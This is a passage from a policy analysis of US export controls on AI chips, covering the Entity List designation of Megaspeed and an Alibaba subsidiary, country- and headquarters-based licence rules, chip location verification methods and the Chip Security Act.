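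Renting also gives Washington leverage, because a data centre can cut off a customer within minutes. That leverage is strong over developers that run their products on rented chips every day, but much weaker over those that rent chips for training, because a developer can download a trained model's parameters and keep them permanently. The published files for DeepSeek's V3 model take up about 700 gigabytes, which fits on one portable hard drive. A developer that lost access after downloading its model could keep using it, though it would be unable to train the next one.

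The rule could also reduce Nvidia's revenue. Chinese customers have paid for data centres full of American chips, and Nvidia can spend its share of that money on research. If these customers have to leave, they may move to Huawei's chips and help to improve them. Supporters of the rule can reply that Beijing was already pushing developers in that direction. They can also argue that when AI chips are scarce, each one that a Chinese developer rents is unavailable to someone else. The loss therefore depends on whether other customers want the capacity, and it is too early to tell from the first few weeks of cancelled contracts.

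Closing the rental route may also increase smuggling, because developers who lose legal rentals could be willing to pay more for smuggled chips. Nanos and colleagues report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip needs between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips, far more than C4ADS could trace in shipping records. These figures also suggest that smugglers were selling many chips while renting was still legal, so legal rentals did not prevent smuggling.

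Restricting large training runs is easier to justify than restricting everything a Chinese developer does on rented chips. A developer keeps the model it trains, but running a model abroad leaves it dependent on a data centre that Washington can influence. Above 12 million TPP, the rule treats training and running models the same way, apart from the exemption for recommendation systems. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models in China and run them overseas. They could then serve foreign users from many small data centres, though only if suppliers stop refusing to deal with cloud companies that have Chinese customers.

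## What does listing a data centre operator achieve?

Listing a data centre operator cuts off its legal supply of American equipment and deters some landlords from dealing with it. It does not disable the chips the operator already has or forbid Chinese customers to use them. In the main case so far, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed was listed 17 months after Nvidia had decided to stop selling to it.

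### The seven companies

On 23 November 2026 BIS listed six companies in the Megaspeed group and one that belongs to Alibaba.

| Company | Country in the entry | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Main operating company |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Megaspeed's parent |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed customer |
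| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary that buys servers |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed subsidiary |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Megaspeed subsidiary |

BIS listed all seven companies because it saw a "significant risk" that they were helping, or would start helping, to divert advanced computing goods to unauthorised users or uses. As Bot Mutiny pointed out, BIS did not say in the notice that any diversion took place. Suppliers need a licence to send the companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that goods already on their way on 23 November have until 23 December to arrive under the old terms (*米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒*, 2026).

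The entries for the main company and the Thai subsidiary include the alias "7Road International". This was the Singapore company's name from 2015 until March 2023, so listing it should help sellers who have old contracts or customer records.

The entry for PT Megaspeed International is less helpful because BIS put it under Malaysia, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Malaysian trade ministry counted only two of the seven firms as Malaysian. The licence requirement is the same wherever the company is, but a seller who checked only the Indonesian entries would miss the company.

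BIS named the parent as well as four subsidiaries, which avoided most of the doubt that its SenseTime entry had created. It may still have left gaps, because Megaspeed's 2024 accounts showed seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). Any unlisted subsidiaries that still exist can buy ordinary American goods for their own use, at least until the Affiliates Rule returns.

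### From inquiry to listing

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's site with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments set out these dates in a joint statement in mid-November 2026, a week before the listing. No charges had become public by late November.

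The trade truce with China explains part of the delay, since BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and the Megaspeed notice. It does not explain why BIS did not act in the summer of 2025, when it had already inspected the company. Officials may have wanted to protect the criminal case or thought the evidence was not good enough.

Publicity probably helped end the wait. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned earlier in November in a scandal over his relationship with Alice Huang, and that the notice appeared hours after Nvidia's board brought him back. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance.

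### What the listing added to Nvidia's refusal

Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia. Megaspeed bought many of its machines from server makers, especially Aivres, and internal records obtained by Reuters suggest that it kept ordering. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carried a summary of the largest entries. In one, dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision, Speedmatrix ordered 249 "computing modules" with Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips from Aivres for $804 million.

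If each module was a standard rack of 72 chips, the order was for about 18,000 chips at roughly $45,000 each, close to what Indosat paid per chip. Reuters could not establish which of the orders Aivres fulfilled, so Nvidia's refusal may have worked, but only if Nvidia also stopped its partners from reselling.

A listing in June 2025 would have put every seller under a legal duty, and it would have been public. Distributors could not consult Nvidia's private list, and Nvidia's partner directory still included Megaspeed in late November 2026, as Faisal (2026) noted in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*.

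Much of this benefit had gone by the time BIS acted. Four days earlier, a new rule had started requiring a licence for any restricted AI chips going to Megaspeed in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres either. Megaspeed had also known since the inspection that it was under suspicion, so it had plenty of time to stock up.

### Alibaba's route through Apex

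Apex's immediate owner is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate owner is Alibaba Group Holding, also a Cayman company (Liang 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Apex was established in July 2023. It signed agreements with Megaspeed for computing power in Southeast Asia, some of which run until March 2028.

Under the headquarters test, suppliers needed a licence to sell restricted AI chips to Apex, but until November 2026 they could generally sell them without one to a Singaporean operator that rented them to Apex. The arrangement therefore depended on Megaspeed, not Apex, being the real buyer.

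That distinction looks small in the records, because Apex's deposits were about as large as the price of the hardware. Two entries from March 2025 describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, or about $3.45 million per unit in both cases. Speedmatrix's order from Aivres works out at $3.2 million per module, or $3.8 million with the extra components.

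Some of the quantities match too. Apex had an agreement for 2,248 modules, and Speedmatrix bought 2,248 servers with H200 chips from Aivres. Another Apex agreement, worth $1.1 billion, was for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). A 72-chip Blackwell rack provides 180 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the agreement equals the capacity of exactly 249 racks, and the July order was for 249 modules.

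These matches suggest that Megaspeed ordered particular machines to serve Apex. Speedmatrix also pledged equipment to Apex as security in June 2024, and Cheong and Liang found that the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. Culper Research, an American short-seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, had alleged in May that Alibaba was financing Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The deposits support the financing part of that allegation.

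Investigators could argue that a customer who pays the full price in advance, and can claim the servers after a default, has effectively bought them. Alibaba could answer that big customers often prepay for new capacity and take security for their money, and that Speedmatrix owned and ran the servers throughout. The published entries do not settle the question because they leave out most of the contract terms, and they contain no information about smuggling. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) stressed that the documents do not show hardware reaching China or identify who used the computing power.

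Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to pursue all legal avenues. Its denial and the notice could both be correct, because the denial concerns past conduct and the notice is based on future risk. A lawsuit would face the same poor odds as Changji Esquel's.

Singapore's government did not defend the companies. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said investigations were continuing and that he did not want firms to use the country to get around American export controls.

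Listing Apex has little legal effect on Alibaba. Apex mainly signed contracts and paid deposits, and the Entity List does not restrict payments. Alibaba and the Cayman holding company remain unlisted, so they could set up another Singapore subsidiary to sign the next contract. Even the Affiliates Rule would cover only companies that Apex owned.

The pledge is a partial exception. If Speedmatrix defaulted, Apex already needed a licence to take over the AI chips, and it would now need one even for ordinary American network switches.

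### What an operator loses

The table separates the effects of the listing itself from other pressures on Megaspeed in Malaysia.

| Megaspeed needs | Does the listing require a licence? | Other limits in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Licence required for Malaysia anyway |
| Spare parts and network equipment | Yes, if subject to the EAR | Suppliers may refuse even when no licence is needed |
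| Software updates | Yes, unless the software is published | Vendors may end support contracts |
| Repairs | Yes for American parts and controlled technical data; usually not for labour alone | Risk of working on illegally exported goods |
| A buyer for its servers | No, if the buyer is not listed | Licence for restricted chips, unless the buyer is US-headquartered |
| Space and electricity | No | Landlords are leaving; Malaysia advises against hosting |
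| Loans | No, unless they finance an unlicensed shipment | Lenders may refuse |
| Chinese customers | No | Section 744.24, for large amounts of computing power |

Losing access to spare parts is the slowest of these pressures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded about 220 faults in the chips or their memory in 54 days, or roughly 9% a year. At that rate, even if every fault destroyed a chip and none could be replaced, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years. Newer racks could be less reliable, and a broken switch or cooling pump can idle many chips at once. But an operator can take parts from dead servers and buy some equipment elsewhere. Megaspeed was already buying network equipment from the Chinese suppliers Ruijie and Accelink.

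Landlords can disrupt an operator much faster. *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that DayOne, a data centre company, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, which had rented 18 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia. At the earlier figure of 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per smuggled chip, that capacity would power about 9,000 to 13,000 chips. *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens* (Faisal, 2026) describes DayOne as the second landlord to drop the company and reports that the relationship would end within 90 days.

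No American rule required DayOne to end its tenant's contracts just because BIS had listed the tenant, since renting out a hall with electricity does not send the tenant any goods. But DayOne began calling its lenders on 24 November, the day after the listing, so the listing very probably prompted the decision. The remote-access rule had come into force five days earlier and gave landlords a second reason to worry about tenants with Chinese customers. DayOne has also paused its plans to go public, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

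Malaysia also went further than American law. Its investment agency is advising every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). The advice is not binding, but few operators that need Malaysian permits and American chips will want to ignore it.

BIS encourages such caution. Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) quotes its view that "transactions of any nature with listed entities carry a red flag". Companies that ignore this advice also risk breaking the law, because the EAR forbid anyone to finance, store, service, buy or use an item knowing that someone exported it illegally. A bank or repair company cannot be sure that Megaspeed's servers were exported legally while the Justice Department is still investigating, so the simplest way to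 avoid the risk is to have nothing to do with them.

### Can Chinese customers keep using the chips?

The listing leaves them free to do so, because Megaspeed already possesses the servers and renting them out involves no shipment.

A lot of computing power may be involved. The largest Aivres orders in the Reuters records include 3,450 servers with H100s and 3,066 with H200s. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 52,000 chips, if Aivres delivered every server. A total of this size is plausible, because Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware up to November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Liang cites.

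The remote-access rule is a greater threat to these customers than the listing. Most operators will take its licence deadline of 17 February 2027 seriously, because they could lose access to the new chips they need to stay in business if they miss it. Megaspeed has less incentive to comply, because the listing already puts a presumption of denial on licences for everything it might buy, which leaves BIS little more to withhold. Megaspeed could still commit an offence if it took on new Chinese customers above the threshold without a licence.

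Megaspeed could apply for a licence to continue, but the listing would probably count heavily against it. If the servers shut down, it will more likely be because nobody will house them.

A company that loses its lease has to store, sell or move its servers, and the buyers who would pay most for banned chips are in China. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required 30 days' notice before anyone exports American AI chips, but this doesn't stop people who export them without giving notice. American and Malaysian officials know where Speedmatrix's leased halls are, so they could count the servers before the contracts end. Otherwise, the listing could cause officials to lose track of chips that are now well documented and in a known building.

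The safest legal exit is a sale to an operator headquartered in the United States. Such a buyer would need no licence under the new Malaysian requirement if the seller met the reporting conditions. The buyer would still have to check that the original exports were legal, and Apex would probably have to release its claim on any pledged equipment.

### What a successor could rebuild

Setting up a new company and signing a new contract takes very little time. Apex was less than a year old when Speedmatrix pledged its equipment to Apex. Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia within about two and a half years. Liang found an interior design firm at the official address of Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata.

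Buildings and power take longer. In August 2025 Megaspeed recorded a proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology for a 100-megawatt site in Malaysia, due to be ready in two phases during 2026. An earlier agreement with YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, was for 96 megawatts over seven years and required a $300 million bank guarantee. A new shell company would struggle to get such a guarantee without a rich customer backing it.

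But Megaspeed rents these sites. When DayOne evicts Speedmatrix, the hall, the cooling and the grid connection remain, and another cloud company can move in. That company might serve the same Chinese customers if it obtained the necessary licences or stayed below the threshold. A listing can therefore remove an operator without removing much capacity from the region.

The servers are harder to transfer. Before November 2026, Megaspeed could have sold them to a new, unlisted Malaysian company, as long as the buyer was not acting for Megaspeed or a Chinese firm. Megaspeed's records include a $44 million agreement for 200 H200 servers between two companies in the group, so the group had experience transferring hardware by contract. Such a sale within Malaysia now requires a licence because of the chips and the country, not because Megaspeed is involved.

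### The five-country licence requirement

Since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence to send restricted AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries. In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave an "unacceptable risk of diversion" as the reason. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters in the United States and the seller meets the reporting conditions. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

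This makes listing individual operators in the five countries much less necessary for new chips. A new shell company in Johor needs a licence for its first restricted chip, even if officials have never heard of it. If the requirement had existed in 2024, Aivres would have needed a licence from BIS before sending Speedmatrix any H100 servers, and BIS could have asked who was paying for them.

This depends on how well BIS examines the applications. If officials approved a plausible newcomer without tracing its money, they would make the same mistake through a formal process. Their small staff must now also review chip orders from five more countries. A listing gives them an easy and lasting reason to refuse a known offender.

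Listings also cover items that the country requirement leaves out, such as ordinary switches, processors and software. The exemption for American-headquartered companies extends to their foreign subsidiaries, but BIS could list a subsidiary that misused its chips. The rule mentions Entity List designations as a possible response to foreigners who help others evade it.

The list remains most useful outside the five countries. Tencent's reported rental was in Japan, where a Japanese operator can still buy restricted chips without a licence unless it plans to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. If BIS suspected such an operator of hiding its customers, listing it would require a licence for every further shipment of American equipment to it. In Malaysia, where the chips already need a licence, BIS would do better to spend its time checking the applicants.

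## Would a control tied to something other than a name hold better?

A control tied to where a firm is headquartered holds much better against Chinese AI developers than one tied to a name, because a firm has to leave China to escape it. The other designs are useful against other kinds of evasion, but most of them burden many more firms that have done nothing wrong.

### Five designs compared

| Control tied to | What a firm must change to escape | What the change costs | What the seller must know | Innocent firms affected |
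|---|---|---|---|---|
| A name (Entity List) | The legal entity that buys | A registration fee for a trading company; years of work for a server maker | Who the buyer is, and whether it is buying for a listed party | Few |
| Ownership (the suspended Affiliates Rule) | The listed owners' combined stake | Letting someone else hold most of the shares | Every significant owner, up the whole chain | Thousands of affiliates, and firms whose owners nobody can trace |
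| Headquarters (AI chip rules since 2023) | The place that the whole group is run from | Moving the leadership abroad, often without most of the staff | Where the ultimate parent is run from | Every company based in China, but only for AI chips |
| Country of delivery (five-country rule of November 2026) | The delivery address | A new shipping route, or a data centre elsewhere | Where the chips are going, and whether they will stay there | Every buyer in the country that is not exempt |
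| The chip itself (location checks) | Nothing about the firm; it has to defeat the check | Uncertain, since nobody has run checks on a large scale | Which chips it sold, and where each should be | Every foreign owner of the chips, but lightly |

The difficulty of escaping a listing explains much of the record so far. Listings did little to stop shell trading companies, which are easy to replace, but Nettrix's founders could not rebuild a server maker in a week.

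An ownership rule is harder to evade, but it requires the most work from sellers. A headquarters rule usually requires them to check only where the company is headquartered, which is public for any well-known developer. It works less well against an obscure buyer that hides its parent.

A country rule works best against unknown shell companies, because it needs the least information about the buyer. But the five countries covered since November have about 600 million people, and a Brazilian bank or a Thai university now needs its supplier to get a licence. Smugglers can also change their route. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes shipments, traced by C4ADS, that passed through India as well as Malaysia, and India is not one of the five.

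The range of goods a control covers matters as much as the number of firms. The headquarters test applies to every company in China, but most of them never buy an AI chip. The Affiliates Rule would cover fewer companies but everything subject to the EAR, which is why American exporters complained about medical products. BIS could keep most of the benefit for AI policy, and disrupt ordinary trade much less, by applying an ownership rule only to advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

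### Manus and the move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a market or building a website. Its founders developed it in China and launched it in March 2025. That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment in the company. By the summer, Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, reportedly taking about 40 core technical staff and laying off most of its other employees in China. At the end of December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

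Manus's position under the chip rules would have changed twice within a year. While it was based in China, sellers' licence applications faced a presumption of denial wherever they delivered the chips. After the move, sellers could have supplied it in Singapore without a licence, at least until November 2026. With Meta as its ultimate parent, it could have qualified for the exemption for American-headquartered companies even after that date.

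Manus had little need for this freedom because it built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. A developer that trains large models would gain more from moving but find it harder. Zhipu, for instance, has taken money from funds linked to several Chinese cities, which are unlikely to want the company to leave.

China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review whether the sale of Manus complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. In April the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

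This reaction strengthens the American headquarters test, because founders who want to move now have to worry about their freedom to travel and whether they could ever sell the company. But the effect depends on Beijing wanting its developers to stay. If it wanted one of them to buy chips abroad, it could let the firm open a nominal head office in Singapore while the real management stayed in China.

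Whether such a move would work depends on what "headquartered" means. The EAR's general definitions have traditionally not included the word, so sellers have had to use its ordinary meaning. Incorporation abroad is clearly not enough, since Alibaba's parent is a Cayman company, yet its Singapore subsidiary still counts as Chinese under the chip rules. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about which American state a company belongs to, the Supreme Court looked for the "nerve center" from which senior officers direct the business, and warned that an office used only for board meetings would not qualify. The ruling does not bind BIS, but a cautious seller could ask where the senior officers of a recently moved customer direct its business.

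The Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese technology is broader. It covers companies based or incorporated in China, and companies anywhere that are at least half owned by Chinese citizens or firms. A start-up whose Chinese founders moved abroad but kept most of the shares could escape the headquarters test and still fall under this rule. BIS could adopt the same definition for chips, but sellers would then have to find out the founders' citizenship, and the rule would affect many emigrants with no remaining connection to the Chinese state.

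That seems a poor trade, because Washington should worry more about sham moves than real ones. A listed laboratory that sets up a new subsidiary keeps the same staff, managers and government, so its escape defeats the purpose of the control. A developer that really moves to Singapore has put its managers and contracts under a government that cooperates with American investigators.

### Model sales to Singapore units

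American rules on AI models have mostly lacked a headquarters test, and Chinese companies have benefited. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* summarised a July 2026 Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which does not restrict exports. The sales were legal because the rules blocked direct access to only a handful of the strongest models.

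The same subsidiaries could not have bought a restricted AI chip unless their supplier got a licence. They could use the models without changing anything, because the companies already had offices in Singapore.

American developers have filled the gap with their own rules. OpenAI blocks users in mainland China but sells to some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can watch for misuse. It told the newspaper that nationality alone should not decide access. Google also sells in Singapore and Hong Kong, and forbids customers from using its models for distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and the foreign firms they own.

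Anthropic's rule is the strictest, but it works only if the company knows who its customers are. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created about 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with Claude. OpenAI's approach leaves more customers using their real names. This may have helped in June 2026, when OpenAI suspended access for users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation and reported them to the government. But a company with a legitimate account can also open fake ones, so selling to it openly doesn't guarantee that it will follow the rules.

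Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, told the newspaper that Chinese firms should not have access to the most advanced models, no matter where they log in from. A headquarters test for models would achieve this in theory, but it would be harder to enforce than the one for chips, because a developer has to check millions of accounts, while a server maker sells large orders to far fewer customers.

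### How a location check works

A control on the chip itself does not depend on the buyer's identity. In the most promising version, a server at a known location sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key unique to it and sends it back. The server checks the signature to identify the chip and measures how long the reply took.

A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If the round trip between a server and a chip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 100*t* kilometres away by ordinary cable. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area.

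Location verification can be accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell apart neighbouring data centres in Johor.

A slow reply is harder to interpret, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an owner could add delays to hide where a chip is. The owner could also use faster private cables to make the chip seem closer than it is, or take over one of the servers. A chip that is switched off in a warehouse cannot reply, so the check would miss diversion on the way to the data centre. But if BIS knew which chips should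 be running, a long silence would be a good reason to investigate.

### Which checks are feasible?

Avellar and Grunewald examined ten checks that regulators or companies could introduce within about a year. Six of them establish where a chip is.

| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Sellers can forge papers |
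| On-site inspection | High | Expensive, and owners can stage it |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Owners can substitute AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | The same, though unexpected requests make it harder |
| Ordering the return of randomly chosen chips | High | Owners can swap serial numbers or send replicas |
| Timing replies from the chip | High | Manipulated networks; no view of chips in transit |

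The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. Timing replies looks cheap. The researchers estimate that developing the chips' software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy fewer than four of the Blackwell racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered from Aivres. The estimate does not include investigators to follow up suspicious results, who may well cost more.

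Physical inspections can also fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, they showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers in place of servers that were already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check the credentials of the company's representatives and confirm that the machines run.

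Under the return method, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to an American embassy or a similar office. Avellar and Grunewald do not expect this to disrupt data centres much, citing replacement rates for Nvidia's A100 and H100. The newest racks may be more of a problem. Nvidia solders two Blackwell chips and a processor onto one board in its GB200 systems, so an owner would have to send the whole board.

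CSET is more sceptical about mailing chips in for inspection. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four of the centre's criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Mailing chips in fell short on security. CSET's judgement seems the better one until somebody has tested whether embassy staff can recognise a good replica.

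CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, since investigators can't tell from an alert about one chip who moved it or what happened to the rest.

The other four methods in the September paper check the customer or the use. Closer checks on who owns a customer received a medium rating, because commercial databases can be incomplete or out of date. Independent audits of those checks also received a medium rating, as did audits of how much computing power a cloud company gives each customer. Comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business received a low rating. Better technology has therefore helped less with hidden ownership than with hidden location.

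BIS would need more staff for any of this. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, nearly twice its 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the work.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require checks of this kind on restricted AI chips. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

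The Chip Security Act's central requirement has become looser. The text that the House Rules Committee (2025) published that August required a mechanism for verifying a chip's location to be in place before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has reached a forbidden destination, and the Commerce Department could choose among several. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), already listed on-site audits, certificates from American-headquartered companies and timed replies as alternatives. The department could therefore comply with the act without requiring any chip to report its position.

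Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March text for requiring only "periodic" inspections, which an owner can prepare for. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the Super Micro indictment suggests that the concern is justified. The March text also gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. At Megaspeed's rate, one customer could buy tens of thousands of chips in that time.

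The House committee approved the bill by voice vote a week after the indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate version would probably include it and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the final text in late November, and the act was not law in early December.

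In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

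Nvidia's own conduct has since made the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. On 30 November it said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. It will also apply the new American rules on remote access in every country, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will take effect.

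The tool still has large gaps. It relies on signed replies that work only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to Voltgrid News, so it would not cover the roughly 52,000 H100s and H200s in Megaspeed's largest orders. Researchers have, however, built a simple prototype of a location check for the H100. Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He added in his written testimony that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

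### What location cannot reveal

Location checks can counter smuggling but have almost no effect on renting, because knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. INF Tech's Blackwell chips would have passed every location check, because they were in Jakarta, where Indosat had said they would be.

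The same article argues that tracking is not feasible on a large scale, partly because a chip sits inside a server, which may be subject to a complicated chain of contracts. This is less convincing, because the timing method identifies the chip directly and needs no information about the contracts.

Smuggling is large enough to justify some effort to stop it. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Researchers have to infer most of that number from the cases investigators happened to find, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

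A more serious concern, raised by CSIS, is whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology that reports on its owner. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in the H20 chip, and buyers elsewhere may have similar fears. A system that measures only how long a chip takes to reply would reveal much less than they imagine, but Nvidia would have to convince them of that.

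Supporters answer that checks could lead to more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the act, argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale diversion. With reliable checks, it could approve more sales. This would be especially useful in the five countries, where BIS could quickly approve chips for the Brazilian bank on condition that the chips keep responding from Brazil. The checks would then reduce the main drawback of a country rule.

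### Developers outside China

BIS can use the Entity List against a developer in almost any foreign country, and has listed firms from friendly ones. In November 2021 it listed NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker. In February 2024 it listed Sandvine, a Canadian company whose equipment governments had used to censor the internet. Sandvine changed its leadership and promised to leave dozens of countries, and BIS removed it eight months after listing it.

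Sandvine's case suggests that a listing can change a firm's conduct when the firm depends on American goods and believes that officials will reward a change. An AI developer in France or the United Arab Emirates might respond similarly. A listing would also restrict a French developer's supply of chips far more than it restricted Zhipu's, because French companies can ordinarily buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. Once listed, the developer would immediately need a licence and face a presumption of denial. Such a listing would do serious diplomatic damage, which is probably the main reason BIS has not made one.

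The Entity List does not reach American developers, and Washington used a different instrument to restrict one in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The order came on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

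The order avoided the Entity List's trouble with evasion because it named a company with a known address and American assets, and restricted what that company could supply. It was also the least targeted of the controls in its effect on others, because businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

The June order did not restrict Anthropic's own computing power. The company could keep buying chips and training models, since domestic sales are not exports. The order stopped a domestic developer from supplying foreigners, whereas the Entity List stops suppliers from helping a foreign developer. If the government wanted to keep chips from an American developer, it would need a law that does not depend on export.

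### Proposals for an international regime

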